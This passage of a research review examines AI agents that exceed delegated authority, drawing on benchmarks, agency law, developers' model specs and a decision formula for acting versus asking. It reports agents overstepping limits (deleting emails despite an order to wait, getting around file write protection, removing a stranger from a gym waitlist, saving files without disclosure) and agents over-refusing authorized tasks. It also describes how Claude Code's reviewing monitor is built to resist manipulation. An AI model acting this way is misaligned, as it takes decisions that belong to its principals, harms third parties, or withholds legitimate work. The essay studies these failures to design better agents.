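A better test would require agents to ask at a particular point in a randomly chosen half of each task's runs. Even then, asking might look more effective than it is in practice, because the simulated user answers every question and refuses any proposed action on the forbidden list, whereas most testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved a dangerous command.

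### Why 19.2% is not the everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but this follows only if the user's tasks resemble those in the benchmark. The researchers started from cases where an agent had already overstepped, included a pressure to overstep in each task, and did not block the agent when it did. Most everyday requests probably contain no such pressure.

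The rate could also be too low for some kinds of work. It counts only the actions on each task's list, so it misses any other overreach. Runs were limited to 35 turns and five minutes, which leaves out problems that emerge over days of work.

Other tests have produced very different rates, depending on how researchers wrote the tasks:

- Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and 17.1% of those without it.
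- Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, made instructions for maintaining software systems vague in several ways. In runs where the agents acted, they crossed a boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the configuration.
- Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a simulated user continue 100 real coding sessions. About seven in ten runs got the lowest possible score for overreach. But the share in which an agent did what the scenario was designed to detect ranged from 1% for using a colleague's login to 94% for getting around a file's write protection.

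Lim and Neo also repeated the protected-file scenario with a written rule against editing such files. With the rule, two of the three models never tried to get around the protection, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. Much of the overreach in that scenario therefore came from agents treating the protection as a fault to repair.

Evidence from real work is harder to turn into a rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight for every 100 sessions, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. This count excludes overreach that developers didn't notice or mention, as well as violations of explicit constraints, which are a separate and much larger category. A session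 can also contain many tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 19.2%.

### Who decided where the boundary was

The boundary in each AuthorizationBench task comes from a source case in which somebody thought the agent's action went beyond its assignment. That is a reasonable basis for the 44 original tasks, but the other 242 apply a similar boundary to a new situation, where people may feel differently. For example, someone who objects to an agent posting on a public forum might not mind it replying in a family group chat.

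Two people reviewed 35 of the tasks and mostly judged them plausible and faithful to their sources. But nobody asked real users whether they minded what the agents did. The user in these tests was simulated by a language model, which had a fixed intent, a list of actions to refuse, and instructions never to expand the agent's authorization. If an agent reported that it had already overstepped, the simulated user had to tell it to stop and finish, without praising it. A real person might have decided that the extra step was a good idea, but the simulated user could not.

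In one close case, a principal asked an agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier, along with a short memo. The human judge counted the additions as overreach, while the AI judge saw them as context. A booking agent might well need to know the venue, and many performers would be annoyed to be asked about it, but others might not want to reveal where they were playing.

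### Overreach that does no harm

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent wrongs its principal when it exceeds the scope it was given, even if it does no further harm, because delegation depends on the agent staying within that scope. They add that overreach damages trust and the principal's sense of control, and that people may have to answer at work for what their agents do.

The first part of this argument is about who gets to decide. If Emily asked only for suggestions, the decision to delete her promotions was hers, even if she would have deleted them too. The claim about trust is a prediction about how people react, and a test with simulated principals can't check it. The students in the OpenClaw study wanted the chance to approve an email even though most thought it was adequate or good, but their trust in the agent didn't clearly fall.

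The paired tasks give a more practical reason to count harmless overreach. Most of these agents showed little sign of overstepping less often when harm would follow, so an agent that deletes promotions without authorization may be just as likely to delete something important. If agents had overstepped far less often in the harmful cases, a developer could treat the harmless ones as sensible flexibility.

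One objection is that a user may welcome a helpful extra step. Many people would not care, for instance, if an agent reacted to its principal's pull request (a proposed change to shared code) without being told to, which is one of the paper's examples of harmless overreach.

Some evidence suggests that people judge steps the user didn't request less strictly than models do. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged whether an agent should act, ask or refuse in 156 short scenarios. Twelve pairs of scenarios had the same proposed action but different instructions. In one pair, the agent proposed moving a meeting. The user had asked for this in one scenario, but in the other had only asked the agent to check the calendar for conflicts. When the user hadn't requested the action, the share of the students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and most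 of the students still favored acting in eight of the 12 scenarios. For each of the ten models that judged the same scenarios, the share of answers in favor of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points.

Three students' judgments about an imaginary user's calendar can't settle what real users want, but a similar disagreement arose when a person checked the automated verdicts in Lim and Neo's study. In three cases, an agent answered a question and also edited comments or documentation. The person did not count this as overreach, although the study's written criteria did. Lim and Neo kept the strict criteria because an unstated exception for minor edits would have changed what they were measuring. That makes sense for a consistent test, but the person's reaction is a hint that users may overlook such edits.

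Yan's participants approved about half of the extra steps they were shown, but unlike Emily, they had the chance to refuse. And if nearly everyone would understand a request to include a certain step, as may have been the case with the call to the airport, the agent hasn't overstepped by taking it. The objection is therefore stronger against drawing the boundary too narrowly than against the claim that crossing a properly drawn boundary matters.

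A strict standard can also make agents less useful. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. AuthorizationBench would detect this failure because it also records completion, but it doesn't penalize an agent for asking needless questions or leaving out an extra step its principal would have liked.

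Researchers could find out how much harmless overreach matters to users by letting agents work on people's real tasks, then asking separately whether the person had authorized each extra step and whether they minded it. Emily might answer no to both, while someone else who was just as sure they hadn't authorized the deletions might want their promotions back.

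## Reading an open-ended instruction: agency law and developers' rules

Zhang and colleagues listed the forbidden actions for every task in AuthorizationBench. Nobody writes such a list outside a benchmark, so an agent's developer needs a general method for working out what an instruction covers. Courts have long had one for human agents, and AI developers now publish rules for their models. The courts' method and the developers' rules both work well in easy cases, but they help much less with a request such as "draft and send an email", where people may disagree about what the words include.

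### What a human agent may do

In the United States, the standard summary of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as having "actual authority" for an act if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it.

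Under Section 2.02, this authority covers whatever the principal expressed or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies, however unusual it is. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context.

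Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a text for law students, gives examples of what an agent does and doesn't have authority to do. A driver who agrees to take a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf. Someone hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that also sends the principal's unrelated claims against the seller to arbitration. In a 2018 case, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

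AI agents will often run into this problem because so many websites require customers to accept terms. By the same reasoning, an agent told to book a gym class could accept the rule on late cancellations but not a twelve-month membership.

The test applies at the moment the agent acts, so the outcome doesn't affect whether the agent had authority. Emily's agent had no authority to delete her promotions, even though she didn't need them. An agent told to delete all newsletters would have authority to delete the one with concert tickets in it, as long as it had no reason to notice the tickets. If it did notice them, it could no longer reasonably believe that its principal wanted that newsletter deleted.

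An agent's authority also ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree, or if the principal withdraws it and the agent has notice. Summer Yue never authorized her agent to delete anything, but even if she had, her order to stop would have ended a human assistant's authority as soon as the assistant received it. Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to comply with the lawful instructions they have received, so a human assistant could hardly defend the deletions by saying they had forgotten the instruction to wait.

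Most instructions leave much more open. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which site to use, which customers to approach or how to market anything.

According to Kolt, the Restatement's official comments recognize that even when an instruction is clearly worded, the agent still has to decide what to do when the time comes, and should make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants. A principal may even leave an instruction vague on purpose, expecting the agent to be better placed to decide later. In some circumstances the agent has to go back and ask. But asking burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating, and none of this provides a formula for when a question is worth asking.

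### Informing the principal and getting approval afterwards

Section 8.11 requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's duties. Kolt adds that agents must disclose their own breaches. The OpenClaw agent that saved a schedule in students' folders without mentioning it arguably fell short of this standard, although the file was harmless. Andrew's gym agent told him that it had removed a stranger from the waitlist, but telling him afterward doesn't make up for the missing authority. He could have said no if the agent had told him its plan beforehand.

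Disclosure also lets a principal approve an act after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. Suppose a human assistant buys a plane ticket without authority, and the traveler learns of it but takes the flight anyway. The law then generally treats the purchase as if the traveler had authorized it from the start. The traveler normally has to know the important facts before taking the flight, and can't keep the ticket while refusing to pay for it.

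If Emily learned that her agent had deleted her promotions and told it that was fine, she would be doing something similar. Her approval would settle the matter between them, but it wouldn't show that the agent had read her instruction correctly, because the agent couldn't have known that she would approve. A developer who counted every forgiven act as a success would be teaching agents to act in the hope of being forgiven. Approving one deletion also doesn't authorize the next. But a principal who knowingly accepts the same thing week after week, as Siegler did with the unrequested list of messages awaiting a reply, may eventually give a reasonable agent grounds to think it is welcome.

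The Restatement sets a demanding standard for consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as working for a competitor. Under section 8.06, the agent must disclose all the material facts it knows or should know. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that would be normal in the relationship. Developers don't have to apply this standard to permission prompts, but it would be a good one to use. The prompt in Hossain and colleagues' example, which showed a file's name but not the invoices inside it, would not meet it. A standing rule that allows every Python program would probably not meet it either.

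### How far the analogy holds for software

Strictly speaking, these rules don't bind an AI agent. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal, and software is not a person.

Some legal scholars have rejected the comparison outright. Kolt cites DeMott, a law professor and the Restatement's reporter, who likened software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine" in 2006. Bellia similarly argued in 2001 that bots do what people have programmed them to do, without exercising judgment. On this view, the user has simply operated a machine, and the software can't exceed its authority.

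Kolt replies that such descriptions are no longer accurate, because AI agents can now deceive people and strategically withhold information. The gym booking supports Kolt, since Andrew neither programmed the removal nor knew it was possible. But the older view may still be right about who should be held responsible. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets people act through agents but doesn't let them escape the consequences of their choices. So Andrew might bear some responsibility whether a court saw his software as an agent or as a tool.

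Developers can borrow the law's method of interpretation, asking how a reasonable assistant would understand "sort out my inbox", without adopting its rules on liability. But some of the law depends on what the agent knew, and Kolt points out that establishing what an AI system knows is an open scientific question. The reasonable-person test partly avoids this problem because a reviewer can look at the messages the agent had and ask what a sensible person would have concluded from them.

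The duty of loyalty needs more adapting for AI agents. It exists mainly because human agents are tempted to serve themselves. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, but notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced ones. A human agent may not exploit a gap in the principal's instructions for its own benefit or a third party's without consent. Applied to software, this rule would stop a shopping agent from treating "buy me running shoes" as permission to choose whichever shop pays its developer.

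Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. If so, developers can't rely on penalties and have to teach their models to interpret instructions well.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (version dated October 27, 2025), list as one risk that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should respect the underlying intent of an instruction as well as its wording, and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* says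 the aim is for agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This addition brings the Spec closer to section 2.02, under which a meaning the agent already knows takes priority.

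*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older desktop example has the same flaw. Hardly anyone would take "clean up" to mean deleting everything, but a user could well mean it to include deleting duplicate photos or old installation files, and the example doesn't cover those.

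Anthropic trains Claude on a document called *Claude's Constitution*. In the January 21, 2026 version, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

Claude should also consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards. For example, a user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, though it needn't fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Askell and colleagues add that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, so an agent can't assume that doing nothing is harmless.

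The bug example is the most useful one for delegation because it separates noticing something from acting on it. An email agent could likewise mention that the landlord's letter has gone unanswered but not reply to it. Most of the constitution's other examples of how to read a request concern writing and code, and Askell and colleagues expect Anthropic to give more detailed guidance for agents later.

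OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to act much like the reasonable agent in agency law, but the models answer to more people than a typical human assistant does. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds a product on its models, then the user's instructions. Anthropic uses a similar but less strict order. Users often can't see what the business has told the model, whereas a human agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell both sides that they are doing so.

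These rules also work only if the model can still see the instruction. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, and that users may not realize which parts the model can still see. If compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait, rules for interpreting it could not have helped her agent.

### Literal, purposive and cautious readings

An agent that follows either set of rules still has to decide how far to go beyond the words. On a literal reading, it does what the words cover and nothing else. On a purposive reading, it does whatever serves the goal behind them. On a cautious reading, it does only what the principal would almost certainly accept and leaves the rest until they agree. Simplified versions of three requests show where these readings part:

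| Request | Literal | Purposive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort out my inbox | Group and label the mail | Also archive, unsubscribe and answer overdue messages | Group the mail and suggest what to archive |
| Draft and send an email to my professor | Write it and send it | Send whatever will best achieve the email's aim | Write it and show it before sending |
| Get me into the gym class | Book a place if one is free | Find some way to get a place | Join the waitlist and report back |

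A literal agent is the easiest to predict and check, because anyone can compare what it did with what the user typed. It also can't justify an action by guessing at wishes the user didn't state. Literal obedience would have saved Yue's emails, and it suits people who mean exactly what they say, like those who refused to let a surrogate overrule their decisions about medical research.

But a literal reading gives an agent little guidance when someone says "sort out my inbox", because the phrase hardly names an action. It can also allow too much, since "delete all the newsletters" includes the one with the tickets. The students in the email study got what they literally asked for, and all of them mentioned the missing confirmation. In the gym case, a literal agent would have done better, because it would have answered Andrew's question about the waitlist without changing the list.

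The main reason to interpret instructions in light of their purpose is that people delegate to get something done. The driver can buy fuel only because, under agency law, the meaning of an instruction depends on its objective as well as its words. An agent who understands the purpose can also adapt to unexpected events, as the company commanders did when they kept their superior's intent in mind.

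A goal doesn't specify what the person would give up to reach it, so an agent asked to tidy an inbox could do so by deleting every message. The security researcher who defended the gym agent relied on the goal alone. A more careful purposive agent would consider Andrew's other goals too, and he presumably didn't want to cheat anyone. But the agent would have to guess at each of those goals as well. The purpose of the email is just as unclear, since a student who wants to save time would like the agent to send it, while one who wants to impress the professor might prefer to read it first.

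Caution is attractive because an unnecessary preview wastes only a few seconds, while a sent email can't be taken back. But an agent that only makes suggestions leaves its principal with an unsorted inbox, and previews lose much of their value once people approve them without reading them. Waiting can also do harm, since a place in the class that comes up at six in the morning may be gone by the time Andrew wakes up and answers.

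The Restatement's test combines the purposive and literal readings, since it starts from the principal's objective but limits the agent to what a reasonable person would infer from the words and the situation. For the inbox, this probably covers labelling and archiving but not replying to the landlord. A reply could commit the principal to something, and the landlord can't see what the agent was told. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a human assistant's unauthorized promise may bind the principal if the principal gave the recipient good reason to believe the assistant had authority. Courts may or may not apply this doctrine to an AI agent's email, but the principal would have to deal with the landlord in either case.

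The words "and send" probably give the agent actual authority to send the student's email, unless the context suggests that the student expects a preview. If the student complains that they wanted to see the email first, an agent that knows about the complaint has notice of what they mean by "send" and would exceed its authority by sending the next one unseen. This gives developers a way to handle the disagreement about the students' instruction, since the same words can authorize an agent to send the first email but not the second.

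OpenAI's call for "extra care" with irreversible actions could still justify showing the user the first email before sending it. Even an agent with authority to act may do better to check first, especially when it has never worked for that person before.

### Limits that other people are owed

None of these readings could have justified removing the stranger from the waitlist, because they are all ways of working out what Andrew wanted. Ratification wouldn't have justified it either. If Andrew had approved the removal afterward, he would have become answerable for it without gaining any right to the place.

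The law of agency captures part of this limit, because a human agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions. But taking someone off a gym's waitlist may be legal, and many legal acts are still unfair to other people. Kolt similarly expects that a simple rule against illegal conduct will help but that AI agents will also need subtler rules.

The developers' rules go further. Askell and colleagues recognize a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which would not include a stranger's place in a class. They also want Claude to care about the people it deals with for a user. In a negotiation, for instance, it should be honest and considerate to the other side but not represent its interests. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's 2026 revision includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

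The negotiation example allows an agent to take its principal's side. Andrew's agent could have booked a class the moment booking opened, even if a slower member missed out, because the gym offers places first come, first served. But it could not fairly have taken someone else's place in line.

Other people also have interests in what an inbox contains. For example, a colleague may have written in confidence about an illness. Asking the principal before forwarding that message doesn't protect the colleague, who might object even if the principal consents.

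## Predicting the user's answer and deciding when to ask

An agent could skip many questions if it knew how the user would answer them. Developers have tried to predict the answers from the user's earlier decisions, the wording of the current request, and how the user left their surroundings. All of these predictions are sometimes wrong, so an agent also needs a rule for when a prediction is good enough to act on.

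### Learning from earlier decisions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 205 people in the United States imagine training a personal assistant. Each person decided which personal data the assistant could pass to particular tools, such as a social security number to a tax program. They could tell it to share the data always or never, or answer yes or no once and have it ask again next time. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers included data that the task didn't need.

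The subject of the request made a big difference. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. For travel, they chose "always" 43.9% of the time when the tool was a calendar but 17.8% when it was a cloud drive, where the assistant would fetch things like passport scans. Older participants were less willing to let the assistant share automatically, while people who knew AI well were more willing.

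People also relied on their own idea of what the task required. When the assistant requested data the task didn't need, participants shared it 78% of the time if they believed it was necessary, compared with 38% if they recognized that it wasn't. Many of those approvals probably came from a mistaken belief about the task.

The researchers then built a program to predict the answers. A language model read each person's earlier decisions, along with their age group, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. The program also used collaborative filtering, the technique that shops use to recommend products, to draw on the decisions of people who had answered similarly. Its accuracy depended on how many of the person's earlier requests it had to learn from:

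| Earlier requests available | Correct predictions | Refusals wrongly predicted as approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The predictor was right 66.9% of the time for new users. A program that always predicted "share" would have been right slightly more often, because about 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals. But that program would have got every refusal wrong, while the predictor got most of them right even for new users. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to judge such a predictor.

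The predictor's high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of requests. An agent that relied on them would still have to ask about the other three quarters.

The test also left out the decisions that were probably hardest to predict. Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of the total. The other answers applied to one occasion, and participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Some of these participants, like those in Yan's study who chose "Ask me first", may not have had a settled preference to predict.

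Some people were much easier to predict than others. The program made no mistakes for 12.7% of users, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst. It was right only 49% of the time about one person, who shared freely for travel, health and smart-home requests but usually refused for finance, shopping and social ones. Its accuracy was also low for payment details (59.1%), mostly because it predicted a refusal when the person would have shared. These errors do little harm if the agent asks the user whenever it predicts a refusal.

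All the answers were hypothetical and concerned only data sharing. Someone who always lets an assistant read their calendar may still object when it cancels a meeting.

### The danger of learning from inattentive approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to supervising a coding agent. The agent, also called Hedwig, scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. It carries out high-scoring actions silently, carries out middling ones but mentions them in a summary line, and stops to ask before low-scoring ones.

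The scores change as the developer works. Hedwig asks less often about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more often about a more sensitive file after the developer refuses three. Developers can also set absolute limits, which the software enforces regardless of the score, and can withdraw trust from one part of a project without resetting everything else.

The evidence that this works is limited. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks, once per condition, with invented developers rather than real ones. A language model judged that a cautious developer would want to review four of the 11 changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who wanted no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

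Hedwig also treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so the average user would meet this threshold, as would anyone who clicks "allow" without reading. Salerno and colleagues warned against interpreting repeated clicks this way. The mistake can also persist, because an agent that has stopped asking about a kind of action no longer receives the refusals that would correct it.

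Hedwig has some protection because it also learns from corrections and from how carefully the developer reviews changes. Refusals and corrections usually take more thought than another "allow", so designers of such systems could give them more weight.

Even a refusal can be hard to interpret. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. For example, a user could say "don't do anything that needs my password" instead of "don't read my password file", which leaves the agent free to get the password another way.

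### Comparing the action with the request

Claude Code's auto mode can judge an action without any history of the user's preferences, because a second model compares the action with what the user has said in the current session. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the second model unless a narrow standing rule allows them.

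This reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the full text of any command. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the reviewing model to approve something it otherwise wouldn't. It also removes the contents of files and webpages, because these may contain planted instructions.

The reviewer must then decide whether the user authorized the action, a stricter test than whether the action would help with the goal. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on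 their own computer.

The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model reasons through it step by step. It compares the action with a list of prohibited types, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, then considers exceptions and what the user authorized. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

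This arrangement combines two of the ways to read an instruction. The agent can think broadly about what would serve the user's purpose while it plans, and a more cautious reader checks the riskier steps before the agent takes them.

### Reading limits from the surroundings

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to infer people's unstated limits from the state of a room. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still whole. She might well have broken it by now if she didn't care about vases, so the robot can infer that she wants it kept whole.

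Their program simulates how Alice would have behaved under different possible preferences and favors the preferences most likely to have produced the room as it is. It then weighs these against her instruction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a simpler example, in which an untrodden carpet shows that people have been walking around it.

This method can also reveal what Alice is willing to change. In one test, a toy train was running and one of its two spare batteries was gone. The program inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train running, and it fetched the other one. Two rival methods, which penalized changes to the room, counted using the battery as damage.

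The tests took place in tiny simulated worlds whose rules the program already knew. The program also failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked. An unbroken vase there was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. The gym's waitlist has the same problem. Ordinary members can't remove one another, so everyone still being on the list didn't show whether Andrew would want somebody removed.

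An inbox offers better clues: if someone has kept every letter from their sister for ten years but usually deletes promotions within a day, an agent has good reason to treat the two differently. But this method relies on people having already arranged their inbox as they like it, and they delegate it because they haven't. Someone with four thousand unread newsletters may want to keep them or may not have got round to deleting them.

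Shah and colleagues noted that what the robot infers from the room usually favors leaving things alone, while following an instruction usually means changing something. They suggested that the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

### A rule for acting, asking or leaving alone

Each of these methods gives the agent an estimate of how likely the user is to want an action. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explained how software could use such an estimate to decide what to do. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in the appointment.

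Horvitz gave every outcome a value, depending on what the software did and whether the user wanted it. LookOut weighted these values by their probabilities and chose the option with the highest expected value. The following version adds the possibility that a user who is asked fails to stop an action they don't want:

- p is the chance that the user wants the action.
- b is the benefit if they do.
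- h is the harm if they don't.
- c is the cost of asking.
- q is the chance that a user who is asked stops an unwanted action.

If not acting is worth 0, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)h. Asking is worth pb − (1 − p)(1 − q)h − c, assuming the user always approves an action they want. Asking is therefore better than acting when q(1 − p)h is greater than c, meaning that the expected harm it prevents outweighs the burden of the interruption.

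Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.95, b = 10, h = 100 and c = 1. Acting without asking is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Asking a user who catches every unwanted action (q = 1) is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the agent should ask. But if the user catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking is worth 9.5 − 4.32 − 1 = 4.18, slightly less than acting without asking. With these numbers, asking is better only if the user would catch more than 20% of unwanted actions.

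It would be a mistake to conclude that an agent with an inattentive user should simply go ahead. The next table keeps b, h and c the same and gives the best choice for each value of p:

| Best choice | User catches everything | User catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | p below 10% | p below 91% |
| Ask | p from 10% to 99% | p from 91% to 93% |
| Act | p above 99% | p above 93% |

When the user is inattentive, there are almost no confidence levels at which asking is best, and at most of the levels where the agent should ask an attentive user, it should neither ask nor act. For example, if the agent is 80% sure that the user wants the action, asking an attentive user is worth 7. With the inattentive user, asking is worth about −10 and acting is worth −12, so the agent should do neither.

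An agent can often do better by choosing a milder action. If it moves a message to the trash instead of deleting it permanently, h might fall from 100 to 10. Acting would then be worth 9, more than asking even an attentive user. Horvitz advised software that was unsure of the user's goal to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, for example, it displayed the likely week and let the user choose.

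The formula leaves out the displeasure some people feel when an agent does something they wanted but didn't ask first. If that displeasure subtracts 2 each time, the value of acting in the original example falls from 4.5 to 2.6, and asking becomes the better choice even for the inattentive user. The students who wanted to see their email before it went out may have felt this way, although many people would presumably stop caring after fifty routine messages.

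The formula also includes only the principal's preferences, so before using it, an agent should rule out actions that wrong other people, such as removing a stranger from a waitlist.

### Why fewer questions can protect more

Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, and the user would reject 5% of them. Ten of the actions could do serious harm (h = 100), while the other 90 could do very little (h = 2). If the agent asks about everything and the user catches 13.6% of the unwanted actions, the questions prevent about 8 units of harm and impose a burden of 100 units. If it asks only about the ten serious actions and the user catches half of the unwanted actions among them, the questions prevent 25 units of harm and impose a burden of 10.

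The agent in this example protects the user better with a tenth of the questions only because the user pays more attention. Some evidence suggests that people do pay more attention when they are asked less often. Anthropic's testers and the students who installed phone apps both caught fewer bad requests as they saw more prompts. In Yan's experiment, however, people who saw eight fewer harmless prompts did not block more overreach. The cut from 18 to 10 may have been too small to matter, or the participants may have approved requests for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

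A small experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested clearer questions more directly. The more informative prompt raised the share of unsafe requests that people stopped from 45% to 67.5%, but people took about 2.4 times as long to decide.

If the burden of a question rises in proportion to the time it takes, the longer prompt is slightly worse in the original example, at 5.5 compared with 5.8. Doubling the possible harm makes the longer prompt better, at 3.9 compared with 3.0. Developers should therefore save detailed prompts for serious actions.

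### Where the questions belong

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues treated deciding when to ask questions as a scheduling problem. They had watched people discover an agent's mistake at the end of a task, search through the steps to find it, explain the correction, and wait for the agent to redo everything that followed. Early checks save some of this work but also take time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake.

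Their model searches for the checkpoints that minimize expected total time. In one five-step example, it schedules a check after the second step, which has a 30% chance of going wrong, and another after the third. The agent completes the last two steps without a check between them because they are more reliable.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine people preferred the checkpoints within the task, seven preferred the check at the end and two had no preference. The checkpoints within the task also reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds.

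Most of the saving came from mistakes made early in the task, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for mistakes in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

Six of the seven tasks that each person supervised contained a mistake, and the simulated agent was much less reliable than today's best agents. If the agent made fewer mistakes, checks would save less time and the model would schedule fewer of them. The mistakes were also plain errors, such as picking up a tomato instead of an onion, so the study can't show where an agent should ask about steps that some users would welcome and others would reject.

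The timing result is still a good reason to ask what a request means before planning the work. An email agent could first ask whether to archive or trash old promotions. This interrupts the user once and may settle hundreds of later decisions. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, although many had already overstepped before they first asked.

Other questions have to wait until an irreversible step, because the user can't approve an email's wording before it's written or a price before the agent finds it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be. Salerno and colleagues add that a prompt should state whether the user can undo the action and how.

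The user also has to be ready to answer. Horvitz found that people read longer messages for longer before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer it. An agent working on its own for half an hour could similarly continue with reversible work and save its questions until the user returns, unless waiting would do harm.

### When p and h are guesses

Nobody can look up p or h for an action the user has never considered, so a formula may just make guesses look precise. An agent's own estimate of p is especially doubtful, because an agent that has misread a request may be very confident in the resulting action. If it believes p is 0.995 when p is really 0.95, it will act without asking, which in the original example is worth 4 less than asking an attentive user.

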